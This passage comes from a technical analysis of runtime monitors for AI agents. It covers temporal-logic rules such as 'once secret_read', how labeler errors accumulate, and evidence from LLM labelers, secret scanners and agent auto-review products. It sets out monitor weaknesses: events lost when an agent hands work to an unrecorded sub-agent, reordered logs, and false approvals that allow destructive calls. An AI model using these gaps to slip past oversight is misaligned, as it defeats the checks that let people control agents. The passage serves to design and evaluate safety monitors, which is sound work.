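The formula 1-(1-p)^n assumes that an error on one event doesn't change the chance of an error on another. But a labeler that mistakes a sample key for a real one will probably do so again the next time the agent opens that file. As before, suppose the agent reads no real secret, so every `secret_read` label is false.

### How far dependence can move the risk

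Keep p the same at every event, but let the errors depend on each other in any way at all. The risk of at least one false label then has two limits:

> p ≤ risk ≤ the smaller of 1 and np

- **Lower limit:** a false label at event 1 has probability p and is enough to set the bit, so the risk is at least p.
- **Upper limit:** the chance that at least one of n things happens is at most the sum of their chances, which is np, and no probability exceeds 1.

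The risk equals p if the false labels always occur together. With p = 1%, the labeler would get every event wrong in 1% of sessions and every event right in the rest.

The risk reaches the upper limit when the false labels are spread as widely as possible. Suppose every project has 100 files, the labeler mislabels exactly one, and the agent reads each file once in random order. Each read then has a 1% chance of hitting the mislabeled file, and every session ends with the bit wrongly set to 1.

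So for p = 1% and n = 100, the risk is 63.4% if the errors are independent, but without that assumption it can be anything from 1% to 100%.

### The same file, opened 50 times

If an agent opens one harmless file 50 times and the labeler is a fixed pattern match, the file gets the same label every time, so either all 50 labels are right or all 50 are wrong. The risk of a false block is p, or 1%, while the formula, which assumes independent errors, gives 39.5% with n = 50. For a labeler like this, n should be the number of distinct items it has judged.

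Agents often reread files. *CORVUS* (2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) by Claude Sonnet 4 on a coding benchmark were duplicates. If 100 reads contain that share of duplicates, 74 are distinct and the risk is 52.5% rather than 63.4%. Some of those rereads came after an edit, so the text may have changed, but an edit elsewhere in the file would still leave a sample key in place.

The same text can arrive through different tools, so counting distinct file names isn't quite enough. In sessions that *TraceLite* (2026) analysed, 41.75% of tool results overlapped with another result in the same session. In one example, two different tool calls returned the same list of code changes.

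*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks on cleaner and messier versions of a codebase. On one group of tasks, agents reread files about twice as often in the messier version but opened about the same number of distinct files. If the labeler is a fixed pattern match, those extra reads would add events without adding risk.

There is a similar dispute about errors in the text that language models write. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliability depends on a handful of decision points and stops falling with length once a task has no new ones. It disputes the argument that a long output is almost sure to contain a mistake because every token (a word or part of a word) has its own chance of error. A task with no new decision points corresponds here to a session in which the agent has already read every file it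 needs.

A language model labeler may give different answers to the same input, even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models on one cloud platform compare pairs of answers ten times each on identical inputs. Two runs of the same model disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the model and the benchmark. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites earlier work that found no variation in openly available models run locally at temperature zero.

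Even slight inconsistency in the labeler's answers about the same file matters, because a single "yes" triggers a "once" rule. Suppose 10% of harmless files are borderline, and the labeler marks a borderline file as a secret one time in ten and never marks the others. The average p is still 1%. But if the agent picks a harmless file at random and opens it 50 times, the risk of a false block is 9.9%, because a borderline file will almost certainly get at least one "yes". If the labeler stores its first answer and reuses it for identical text, the risk goes back to 1%.

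The labeler can misjudge the sample key again even if the agent never reopens the file. In the design of Alamdari and colleagues, a label may depend on the whole history so far. A labeler that looks through that history at each step has a new chance to misjudge the key each time.

### Do language models repeat errors on similar text?

Two projects may have READMEs that differ in wording but contain the same kind of sample key. The best evidence on such near-repeats comes from a different task. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short answers to science questions and asked which of ten claims each answer contained. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct labels were known. Haiku marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present and only 0.1% of the present claims as absent.

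Those errors came in clusters. The 180 scored answers covered 13 questions, and three questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, but it would have been 0.47 if the errors had been independent. About half of the difference arose because some claims were harder than others. The rest came from errors that tended to occur in the same answer. Answers to the same question reused identical sentences, so these inputs were more alike than most files would be.

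Asking the same model again won't catch an error it makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on quiz and science questions and found wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 random samples. These errors did not become much rarer in larger models, though other errors did.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that the errors of three leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56 when the models judged which of two responses was better. For ten judges built from smaller open models, the average was 0.21.

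Suppose a monitor accepts a `secret_read` label only if two labelers agree, and each mislabels a harmless event with probability p = 1%. The chance that both mislabel the same event is p² + ρp(1-p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, that is 0.01%. With ρ = 0.21 it is 0.22%, and with ρ = 0.56 it is 0.56%, so the second labeler would remove less than half of the false labels. Nobody in these studies measured ρ for secrets, and it could be lower. Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that the first model consistently got wrong.

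### Differences between sessions and differences within them

Now let p vary across sessions, but keep its average at 1%. Suppose half of all sessions have p = 0 and the other half have p = 2%, with independent errors within each session. At n = 100, the labeler sets the bit wrongly in 86.7% of the sessions with p = 2% and in none of the others, or 43.4% overall. Errors are dependent across the whole set of sessions, because a false label at event 1 means the session has p = 2%, which raises the chance of an error at event 2 from 1% to 2%.

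Alternatively, every session may have the same mix of easy and hard events, such as 50 with p = 0 and 50 with p = 2%. If the errors are independent, the risk is 1 - 0.98^50, or 63.6%.

| How the average of 1% is spread | Risk at n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% at every event | 63.4% |
| Half of sessions at 0, half at 2% | 43.4% |
| In every session, 50 events at 0 and 50 at 2% | 63.6% |
| In every session, 90 events at 0 and 10 at 10% | 65.1% |
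| In every session, 99 events at 0 and one at 100% | 100% |

Differences between sessions lower the risk, and differences within a session raise it. Every row averages one false label per session, but only the first false label in a session changes the bit. If the hard events are concentrated in half of the sessions, those sessions average two false labels each, many of which come after the bit is already 1. If the hard events are spread across all sessions, every session is at risk.

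Uneven error rates within a session can't make the risk of a false label lower than it would be if every event had the average rate. If two events have rates a and b, the chance that both labels are right is (1-a)(1-b), which is ((a-b)/2)² lower than if both had the average rate. Evening out the rates two at a time gives the same conclusion for any number of events.

Guard models that look for prompt injection (text that tries to hijack an agent with hidden instructions) have error rates that depend on a text's wording. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that such models learn to treat words like "ignore" as enough to call a text malicious. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a model called Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

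If every 10-event session has five events at each of those two rates, the risk is 47.8%, slightly above the 47.2% that the average rate gives. If half of the sessions have only events at the lower rate and half have only events at the higher one, the risk is 41.9%. Differences between sessions have the larger effect here, so the formula would probably overstate the risk if rates varied both within and between real sessions.

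Hossain and colleagues use a formula that converts n correlated judgments into n/(1+(n-1)ρ) independent ones. It isn't a general correction, because it describes the variance of an average, not the chance of at least one error. In the example where half of the sessions have p = 2%, ρ is about 0.01, so the formula counts 300 events as 75 and gives a risk of 52.8%. The true risk can't exceed 50%, because the other half of the sessions can never have a false label.

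Sessions often differ because their agents read different text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran a secret scanner on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects. All ten of its findings were false, and six came from one documentation template that showed how to write a database address with a username and password. An agent working on a project with that template could trip the scanner repeatedly, while agents on other projects never would.

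Placeholder strings also cause correlated errors. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that some tools reported strings such as "testkey" and "sampletoken" as secrets. If a popular library put a string like that in its installation guide, a labeler that made the same mistake could block sends in thousands of unrelated sessions.

### What a denial adds

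A denial can also increase n. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks risky tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a call is denied, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. The agent may then try another command or open more files, which gives the labeler more to judge. If errors are independent and a denial adds 20 judged events to a session that would have had 100, the risk at p = 1% rises from 63.4% to 70.1%.

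A "once" rule can't raise its own risk this way, because its bit is already 1 by the time of its first false block, but it can raise the risk for other rules. An agent that can't send because of a false `secret_read` may search more files for a workaround, and a false label on one of them may trigger a second rule, such as "once customer data has been read, do not make payments". False blocks under the two rules then tend to occur in the same sessions, even if the labelers' errors are unrelated.

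Retries can also use up a limit on denials. Auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in total, then asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user. Anthropic says a false positive in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. Under a "once" rule, the bit is still 1 at the next attempt, so three tries in a row at the same harmless send would reach the three-denial limit.

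### Counting sessions instead of events

A per-event error rate is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many sessions a "once" rule will block. It is safer to measure the share of sessions without real secrets that have at least one false label. This share is the counterpart of the false alarm rate that Sadhuka and colleagues control. To measure it, a person needs to check only the events that the labeler marked, since a session without any marks has no false labels.

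Per-event test sets can mislead even when they are large. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the maker of the code editor Cursor tested a classifier that reviews agents' actions. The company started with about 12 hours of developers' sessions and removed repeats of common actions, along with other material, to get 6,122 labeled examples. Removing repeats makes a test more varied, but it gives a common item the same weight as a rare one. If a labeler gets one of 100 distinct files wrong, a test that counts each file once shows an error rate of 1%. If that file is a README that agents open in 80% of sessions, the labeler will set the bit wrongly in at least 80% of sessions.

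Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. We can't calculate either figure from the other, because chats differ in how many actions need review and the agent often gets around a block without involving the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial. The 7% and 10% figures both include correct blocks, so they are not false-block rates.

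Suppose a developer tests N sessions and finds no false labels. If the true share of sessions with a false label is r, the chance of this result is (1-r)^N, or roughly e^(-rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/N.

| Share of sessions to rule out | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

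If one session has a false label, the limit rises to about 4.7/N, and lowering it to 1% takes roughly 470 sessions instead of 299.

These limits hold only if the sessions are independent of each other and about as long as real ones. If all 299 come from one project, they share the same README and may show little more than that the labeler labels that README correctly. Zhu dealt with a similar problem by treating the 13 questions, rather than the individual verdicts, as the independent units. The 95% interval for Haiku's rate of wrongly accepted claims then ran from 5.5% to 15.5%. Treating every verdict as independent would have given an interval of about 8% to 13%, less than half as wide.

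## Which temporal operators amplify false labels, and which amplify missed ones?

So far we have calculated only the risks from false labels under "once". Labelers also miss events, and both kinds of error affect the other three operators differently. To compare the operators, we again assume that errors are independent, and set both the false-label rate p and the missed-label rate q to 1%.

### One labeler, four operators

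"Previous A" copies the label from the previous event, so it has the same error rates as that label. It is wrongly true with probability p if A did not hold at that event, and wrongly false with probability q if A did. Both probabilities are 1%, regardless of session length.

"Once A" treats the two errors very differently:

> wrongly true, if A never held: 1-(1-p)^n
>
> wrongly false, if A held at k of the n events: q^k × (1-p)^(n-k)

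At n = 100, the first risk is 63.4%. The second is much smaller, because the labeler has to miss all k real events and also make no false label at any of the others. It is 0.37% with one real event among the 100, and 0.0037% with two.

The second risk is so low partly because a false label can set the bit that a missed event should have set. The labeler misses the single real event in 1% of these sessions, but in 0.63% of sessions it misses the event and sets the bit anyway by mislabeling something else, so "once A" is wrongly false in only 0.37%. If a developer removed every false label and left q unchanged, that error rate would rise to 1%.

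"Historically A" uses a latch that works the other way round. Its bit starts at 1, and the update is "new bit = current label AND old bit", so a single "no" sets it to 0 for good. The formulas are the same with p and q swapped:

> wrongly false, if A always held: 1-(1-q)^n
>
> wrongly true, if A failed at m of the n events: p^m × (1-q)^(n-m)

Suppose an agent stays inside its project folder for 100 events. There is a 63.4% chance that the labeler misses `inside_project` at least once, which makes "historically `inside_project`" false. If the agent instead leaves the folder once during those events, there is a 0.37% chance that the monitor still evaluates "historically `inside_project`" as true.

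"A since B" depends on two atoms. Its update is:

> new bit = B label OR (A label AND old bit)

Take `login` as B and `no_logout` as A, and suppose the agent never logs in or out. A false `login` label sets the bit. The bit stays at 1 until the labeler marks some event as a logout, which amounts to a missed `no_logout`. Let p be the false-label rate for `login` and q the missed-label rate for `no_logout`. The bit can be wrong after event n in two ways. Either event n itself gets a false `login` label, or the bit was already wrong and event n gets two correct labels. The chance of two correct labels is r = (1-p)(1-q), and adding up over n events gives:

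> wrongly true, if B never held and A always did: p × (1-r^n) / (1-r)

At n = 100 this is 43.5%, well below the 63.4% for "once". It levels off at about 50% because false logout labels keep clearing false login labels. If q is 0, nothing clears the false logins and the formula reduces to 1-(1-p)^n, the same as for "once".

Now suppose the agent did log in, the labeler caught it, and d events have passed without a logout. One missed `no_logout` is enough to make "since" false:

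> wrongly false, ignoring false B labels: 1-(1-q)^d

With d = 100, that is again 63.4%. False `login` labels would sometimes restore the bit, which lowers the risk to 43.1% at p = 1%. "Since" therefore amplifies both false labels of B and missed labels of A. A real logout or a new login can end either error, but no real event can clear a false "once".

"Once" and "historically" have well-known forward-looking counterparts, "eventually" and "always". "Eventually A" means that A holds at some event in the whole trace, and "always A" means that it holds at every event. "Once A" is true at event n exactly when the first n events guarantee "eventually A", and "historically A" is false at event n exactly when those events rule out "always A". The same error formulas apply, so one false label can wrongly settle "eventually A" as true, and one missed label can wrongly settle "always A" as false.

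Before A first occurs, a monitor has no verdict on the future-time formula "eventually A", because A may still occur, but the past-time formula "once A" is false. A monitor that must allow or deny a call immediately needs a definite value, which is one reason to write its rules about the past.

### "Always trusted" and "never untrusted"

The mirror symmetry between "once" and "historically" follows from the equivalence of H A and "not O not A". For trusted pages, it reads:

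> H trusted = not O untrusted

Suppose a shopping agent may place an order only if every page it has read came from a trusted source, and the labeler wrongly rejects 1% of trusted pages. These errors count as missed labels (q = 1%) if the rule is written with `trusted`, but as false labels (p = 1%) if it is written with `untrusted`. Either way, the monitor has a 63.4% chance of wrongly blocking the order after 100 trusted pages.

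A latch amplifies whichever error can flip it. "Once" flips on a "yes", so it accumulates wrong yeses, and "historically" flips on a "no", so it accumulates wrong noes. Whether those errors count as "false" or "missed" labels depends partly on vocabulary.

If the atom is `trusted`, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that the labeler accepts one untrusted page in a thousand. To estimate how often trusted pages will cause a block, the developer instead needs the false negative rate, which is the share of trusted pages that the labeler rejects.

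The renaming also assumes that the labeler always answers yes or no. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat a missing atom as false. In their example, a rover inspects waste barrels at a nuclear site, and one rule is that when it finds no cut in a barrel, it should move on to the next. A standard monitor counts the rule as satisfied if the record contains no cut, even if the rover's sensors couldn't have detected one. Ferrando and Malvone replace each atom with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that an event can have neither.

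With separate atoms for "trusted" and "untrusted", the two wordings are no longer equivalent. Suppose the labeler never makes a mistake but leaves 2% of trusted pages undecided. A rule that requires every page to be known as trusted fails at the first undecided page, so it has a 63.6% chance of failing in a session of 50 trusted pages. A rule that requires no page to be known as untrusted never fails in such a session, but it also lets the agent order after an undecided page that really was untrusted.

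### The same error in two rules

Here are two rules that use "once" in opposite places:

> `send_external` implies not O `secret_read`
>
> `destructive` implies O `approved`

The first is the secrets rule, and the second is an approval rule like the one Kekatos and colleagues tested. If both labelers have a false-label rate of 1%, and nobody reads a secret or approves anything in a session of 50 judged events, each rule's bit has a 39.5% chance of being wrongly set to 1 by the end.

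A false label causes a false block under the secrets rule, which a user can see and complain about, but a false allow under the approval rule. The agent may delete a database because the labeler mistook "ack" in a tool name for consent twenty events earlier, and since nothing is denied, no one is alerted to the mistake. The false allow lasts as long as the false block would and covers every later destructive call.

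Missed labels have the opposite effects, and the approval rule tolerates them much better than the secrets rule does. If the labeler misses a real approval, the monitor denies the deletion and the agent can ask the user again. With q = 10%, the chance of still being blocked is 10% after one real approval and 1% after two, ignoring false labels. An agent that reads a password file usually has no reason to read it again, so the labeler often has only one chance to catch the read for the secrets rule.

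That affects where a developer should set the labeler's threshold. A stricter threshold makes sense for `approved`, because false labels accumulate and cause serious damage, while the agent can fix a missed one by asking the user again. For `secret_read`, a stricter threshold reduces false blocks but lets more leaks through.

There is a simple way to tell which direction an error will push. In all four operators, changing a label from "no" to "yes" can turn the operator from false to true but never from true to false. Only a negation reverses the direction. So write down the condition under which the monitor allows a call, and count the negations that apply to each atom:

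- The secrets rule allows a call if it is not `send_external`, or if not O `secret_read`. Each atom has one negation, so a false label of either can only make the monitor stricter.
- The approval rule allows a call if it is not `destructive`, or if O `approved`. A false `destructive` makes the monitor stricter, and a false `approved` makes it laxer.

With an even number of negations, including none, false labels can only cause false allows and missed labels can only cause false blocks. With an odd number, it is the other way round.

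The count gives the direction of an error, and the operator around the atom determines how long the error lasts. In the secrets rule, `send_external` isn't inside any temporal operator, so if the labeler mistakes an internal message for an external one, the error affects only the decision about that message. A false `secret_read` in the same rule affects every later send.

Some policies use the same atom to permit one action and forbid another. A company might require an approval before a payment and also forbid changes to the payee's bank details after an approval. A false `approved` would then allow a payment that nobody approved and block a legitimate correction to the bank details. No threshold for that labeler is safe for both rules, so it may be better to use a separate labeler for each.

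The next table combines the operator, its place in the rule and the label error. The percentages are for p = q = 1% and 100 events. In the last two rows, p applies to `login` and q to `no_logout`. "The history ends" means the session ends or the monitor's record of it expires.

| Operator | Place in the rule | Label error | Decision error | Lasts until | How the risk grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
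| Y `secret_read` | deny if | false | false block | the next event | stays at p, 1% |
| Y `secret_read` | deny if | missed | false allow | the next event | stays at q, 1% |
| O `secret_read` | deny if | false | false block | the agent reads a real secret or the history ends | 1-(1-p)^n, 63.4% |
| O `secret_read` | deny if | missed | false allow | the next `secret_read` label | q^k(1-p)^(n-k), 0.37% for one real read, and falls with each further read |
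| O `approved` | allow only if | false | false allow | a real approval or the history ends | 1-(1-p)^n, 63.4% |
| O `approved` | allow only if | missed | false block | the next `approved` label | q^k(1-p)^(n-k), 0.37% for one real approval, and falls with each further one |
| H `trusted` | allow only if | missed | false block | the agent reads an untrusted page or the history ends | 1-(1-q)^n, 63.4% |
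| H `trusted` | allow only if | false | false allow | the next page labeled as not trusted | p^m(1-q)^(n-m), 0.37% for one untrusted page, and falls with each further one |
| `no_logout` S `login` | allow only if | false `login` | false allow | the next event labeled as a logout, or a real login | p(1-r^n)/(1-r), 43.5%, and levels off at about 50% |
| `no_logout` S `login` | allow only if | missed `no_logout` | false block | the next `login` label, or a real logout | 1-(1-q)^d, 63.4% |

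The figures for missed reads and missed approvals are the chance that the bit is still wrong at the end of the session. If a missed secret read comes early and the agent sends a message right after it, the message gets through in nearly 1% of cases, because a false label is unlikely to have set the bit by then.

### Lost, repeated, reordered and corrupted events

Researchers in runtime verification have studied the related problem of monitors that receive a damaged record of events, though for a long time most set it aside. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues note in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) that most work on distributed systems assumed messages are never corrupted, lost, duplicated or reordered.

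Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, dropped that assumption. Their examples include data from a Mars rover that reach Earth out of order, and a debugging channel for processors that can lose data during a burst of events. They describe the damage as four *mutations* of a trace:

- Loss deletes one event.
- Repetition, which they call stutter, inserts a second copy of an event right after the first.
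- Reordering swaps two neighbouring events.
- Corruption replaces one event with any other.

A property is *immune* to a mutation if the monitor always reaches the same verdict on the damaged trace as on the original. If a property isn't immune, one of its verdicts may still be *trustworthy*, meaning the monitor reaches that verdict on the damaged trace only if it would have done so on the original.

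Kauffman and colleagues work with future-time formulas, but their definitions also apply to the value of a past-time operator at the end of a trace. The next table shows tests of "once `secret_read`" on two four-event traces. The correct final value is "yes" for the first trace, where the agent reads a secret at event 2, and "no" for the second, where it reads none.

| Mutation | Value if a secret was read at event 2 | Value if no secret was read | Result for "once" |
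|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of event 2 | **no** | no | only "yes" is trustworthy |
| Repetition of event 2 | yes | no | immune |
| Swap of events 2 and 3 | yes | no | immune |
| Corruption of event 2 | **no** | **yes** | neither value is trustworthy |

Loss can remove a secret read but can't create one, so a "yes" is still correct despite loss. Repetition and reordering don't change whether there is a secret read at all. This agrees with what Kauffman and colleagues prove for "eventually A".

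Label errors belong in the last row, corruption. A false label turns a "no" event into a "yes" event, and a missed label does the reverse. Kauffman and colleagues prove that, under corruption, if a property can have more than one verdict, none of its verdicts is trustworthy. So no choice of temporal operator makes a rule immune to label errors in this sense.

The result depends only on whether an error could ever change a verdict, not on how often one does. Kauffman and colleagues also prove that a property immune to one mutation is immune to any number of mutations of the same kind, so a single error that could change the verdict is enough to fail a property, regardless of session length. "Previous" and "once" both fail the corruption test, but after 100 harmless events "previous" is wrongly true 1% of the time and "once" 63.4% of the time. A developer choosing between operators therefore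 needs the error rates as well.

The theory is more useful when the possible damage is described more narrowly. Kauffman and colleagues suggest that practitioners define their own mutations from what they know about a channel, for example that it may lose low-priority messages but always delivers high-priority ones. A developer may know something similar about a labeler. Suppose it labels a file as secret only when the file's directory exactly matches one on a list, and every file in those directories is secret. The list may be incomplete, so the labeler can miss secrets, but it makes no false labels. A "yes" from "once" can then be trusted, so under the secrets rule every denial of an external send is correct, and only the allowed sends need checking.

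### Immune operators inside rules that aren't

Reordering events can create a false violation of the secrets rule. If an agent sends a message before it reads a password file and the log swaps the two events, the log shows a violation that never happened. The value of "once" at the end is "yes" in either order, but at the moment of the send it is "yes" only in the swapped log.

Kauffman and colleagues deliberately ignore this kind of difference, treating two runs as equivalent if the monitor reaches the same verdict, even one event later. That is reasonable for a ground station that analyses data from a spacecraft. But a monitor that allows or denies each call has to decide at a particular event, so a value that arrives one event late can let a password leak.

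The approval rule has the same weakness. It is a precedence pattern, a rule that allows one event only after another. Kauffman and colleagues sorted the rules from an older survey of specifications and found that 56.8% of those that apply to a whole trace were precedence patterns, including longer chains. These patterns are immune to repetition but not to reordering, so swapping the approval and the deletion changes the verdict. Another 37.2% depend only on whether or how often something happens, and these are immune to both.

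Reordered events are less of a concern for an agent that calls its tools one at a time. Lost events may be more of a concern, for instance if the agent hands part of its task to a second agent whose tool calls the monitor doesn't record. The effect of a lost event again depends on where "once" appears in the rule. Losing a secret read leads to a false allow, and losing an approval leads to a false block.

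The table below shows how the four mutations affect the other operators. Each cell lists the values that may be wrong at the end of the trace.

| Operator | Loss | Repetition | Reordering | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O A | "no" | none | none | both |
| H A | "yes" | none | none | both |
| Y A | both | both | both | both |
| A S B | both | none | both | both |

"Previous" does worst in this table, although it had the lowest risk from label errors in long sessions. A wrong label affects it for only one event, but its value depends entirely on which event came just before. Consider a rule that allows a deletion only if the previous event was an approval. If the log contains the deletion request twice, the event before the second copy is the first copy, so the monitor denies a call that the user has just approved. If the log loses the event between an old approval and the deletion,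 the monitor allows a call that it should deny. By contrast, repeated and reordered events don't affect the final value of "once", but one false label can make it wrong for the rest of the session.

### How many labels make a fact certain?

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) introduces a logic, EDMon, that can express immunity and trustworthiness as formulas. EDMon has one operator for "the events so far guarantee that A is true" and others for each mutation. The verdict "true" is trustworthy if, whenever the received trace guarantees A, every original trace it could have come from also guarantees A.

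Writing the definitions this precisely also exposed some errors. Ferguson and colleagues prove that enough loss, corruption and repetition mutations in a row can turn any non-empty trace into any other. This corrects a statement by Kauffman and colleagues, false as written, that the three together can produce exactly the pairs of original and damaged traces in any given set. The correction doesn't affect the results for "eventually" or "once".

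EDMon can also describe a monitor with two sources of information. Suppose one log may have two neighbouring events swapped, and another may have one corrupted event. Both logs show an approval followed by a deletion, and no event can be both an approval and a deletion. Given only the first log, the deletion might have come first. Given only the second, the approval might be a mislabeled search. A theorem by Ferguson and colleagues implies that the two logs together establish that the first event was an approval. This works only if the logs fail in different ways, much as a second labeler helps only if it makes different mistakes.

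Their most useful result for label errors concerns counting. Suppose at most l events in a trace are corrupted, where l is a known number:

- If the monitor sees A at k+l events or more, A really held at k or more events.
- If it sees A at fewer than k events, A really held at fewer than k+l events.

The first statement holds because at most l of the sightings can be false, and the second because at most l real events can be missing. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that no less demanding threshold would give the same certainty.

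For "once", k is 1. If at most two labels can be wrong, three `secret_read` labels prove that the agent has read at least one secret. But the labels can never prove that it has read none, because even if the monitor has seen no `secret_read` label, the labeler may have missed up to two reads.

The approval rule allows a call because something happened, which enough labels can establish, while the secrets rule allows a call because something did not happen, which labels can't establish if even one of them may be wrong. Under the secrets rule, a monitor can establish with certainty that a denial is correct, but not that an allowed send is.

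A monitor that waits for that certainty, and so needs three labels before it denies anything, will miss a session with a single real secret read. The theorem also requires a fixed limit on the number of wrong labels, and an error rate doesn't provide one. At p = 1%, a session of 100 harmless events has one false label on average, but it could have five.

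## What has been measured about label errors and over-blocking in agent systems?

To measure the "once" effect directly, researchers would run the same monitor on the same sessions with a fallible labeler's labels and with correct ones, then count the sends it denied only because of label errors. Alamdari and colleagues came closest, but their monitor clears its memory after each violation, so they couldn't measure how long a false label lasts. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of systems that track private or untrusted data through a session, which assume the labels are correct and measure how often a system blocks or flags harmless calls.

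### Language models as labelers

Alamdari and colleagues had language models act as agents in three text environments. In Trucks, a logistics puzzle, the agent delivers 20 packages. In TextWorld it cooks a meal, and in ScienceWorld it measures a temperature. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them. Six models then labeled the atoms at each step, such as whether an action loads package 3. The table shows the labelers' accuracy against labels computed from the true state of the environment.

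| Labeler | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In Trucks, though, the largest models were hardly more accurate than the smallest.

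An accuracy figure doesn't give p or q, because it counts false labels and missed labels together. Suppose an atom holds at 5% of events and the labeler is 98% accurate. If all its errors are false labels, p is 2.1% and q is 0, but if all are missed labels, p is 0 and q is 40%. Over 50 harmless events with independent errors, the risk of a false block under a "once" rule could be from 0% to 65.5%.

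The rules in the three environments also differ in how much of the history they depend on. By my count from the published list, 20 of the 27 rules for Trucks depend on the whole history. Twelve let the agent load a certain package at most once, seven require it to deliver one package before another, and one requires it to unload a package before delivering it. Only one of the five ScienceWorld rules depends on the whole history, and none of the four TextWorld rules needs more than a few steps of memory. A wrong label can therefore do the most lasting damage in Trucks, which is also where the labelers did worst.

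A false label can make the monitor report a false violation or miss a real one. If the labeler wrongly marks package 3 as loaded, the real loading later looks like a second one and the monitor reports a violation. If it wrongly marks package 2 as delivered, the agent can deliver package 1 too early and the monitor won't report it. Alamdari and colleagues don't give separate results for the two kinds of rule. They don't give the lengths of the audited logs either, but an agent that loads, unloads and delivers 20 packages takes 60 actions before counting driving.

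Over 40 runs, monitors with language model labelers had higher F1 scores than language models that judged the logs on their own. F1 combines the share of reported verdicts that are right with the share of true verdicts that are found. Even monitors with small labelers beat the largest judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with the facts.

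### A monitor that forgets

Those scores come from a resetting version of the monitor, which reports a violation and then starts the rule afresh. Alamdari and colleagues explain that their basic monitor treats a rule as permanently violated after one violation, which is undesirable if the labeler may have caused that violation.

In the ten-event trace, the labeler marks a sample key in the README as a real one. The resetting monitor would report a violation at event 4, when the agent posts its test results, then clear the false label and report nothing at events 7 and 10. That leaves one false alarm instead of three, although the false label stays in memory until the first send, however late that comes. If the README had contained a real key, the monitor would have cleared that label too and failed to report the later sends.

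The reset also affects the scoring, because the correct verdicts came from the same resetting monitor with perfect labels. The sends at events 7 and 10 therefore don't count as violations, even if the key is real. As a result, the F1 scores are weak evidence of how a monitor that keeps its bit for the whole session would perform.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the effect of length only on language models that judge a trace without a monitor. They generated traces in which each step mentions an animal, a shape, a color and a number, and asked the models whether one thing appeared and another followed at a later step. The gap between the two ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell close to guessing as the gap grew. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple rule but got worse with distance on a more complex one. The researchers left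 their monitor out of this test because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. No one has measured how its accuracy falls with length when the labels are wrong.

They could answer that question with their logs, correct labels and labels from six models. They could run the monitor without resets on the correct labels and on the models' labels, then count the steps at which the verdicts differ. Grouping the results by rule and by position in the log would show whether errors accumulate as the formula 1-(1-p)^n predicts.

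They also tested a monitor that steps in when it predicts a violation within the next three steps. It can choose among five new proposals from the agent, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or take the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. Violations fell, and the agents' task scores did not drop significantly. But these measures all change how the agent picks its next action and leave every type of action available, so the result doesn't show how a lasting ban on sending would affect task scores.

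### From scanner findings to a false-label rate

The Trucks and cooking labels concern actions, but a rule about secrets requires the labeler to recognise a secret in text. Studies of secret scanners rarely count errors per event. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, for instance, reports its ten false findings relative to lines of code.

The false findings amount to one per 29,253 lines. If an agent's typical file read returns 200 lines, the scanner would mislabel about 0.68% of reads, which gives a 49.6% risk of a false block within 100 reads if the errors are independent. Without the six findings from a single template, the rate is 0.27% and the risk is 24.0%. These figures are rough because the 200 lines are an assumption and agents don't open files at random. They do show that a scanner with very few false findings per line can still be unsuitable for a "once"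 rule.

### Label creep

Information-flow control is an older way to prevent leaks. It attaches a security label, such as "secret" or "public", to each piece of data and works out a label for everything made from that data. Under the usual conservative rule, an output is as secret as its most secret input.

This rule suits ordinary programs, where someone can see which inputs a calculation uses. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so one secret document makes every later output secret. As Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, security researchers call this kind of spread *label creep*. It works much like the bit for "once":

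> new context label = the stricter of the new data's label and the old context label

With only two levels, and with "secret" as 1 and "public" as 0, this is the same OR that updates the "once" bit.

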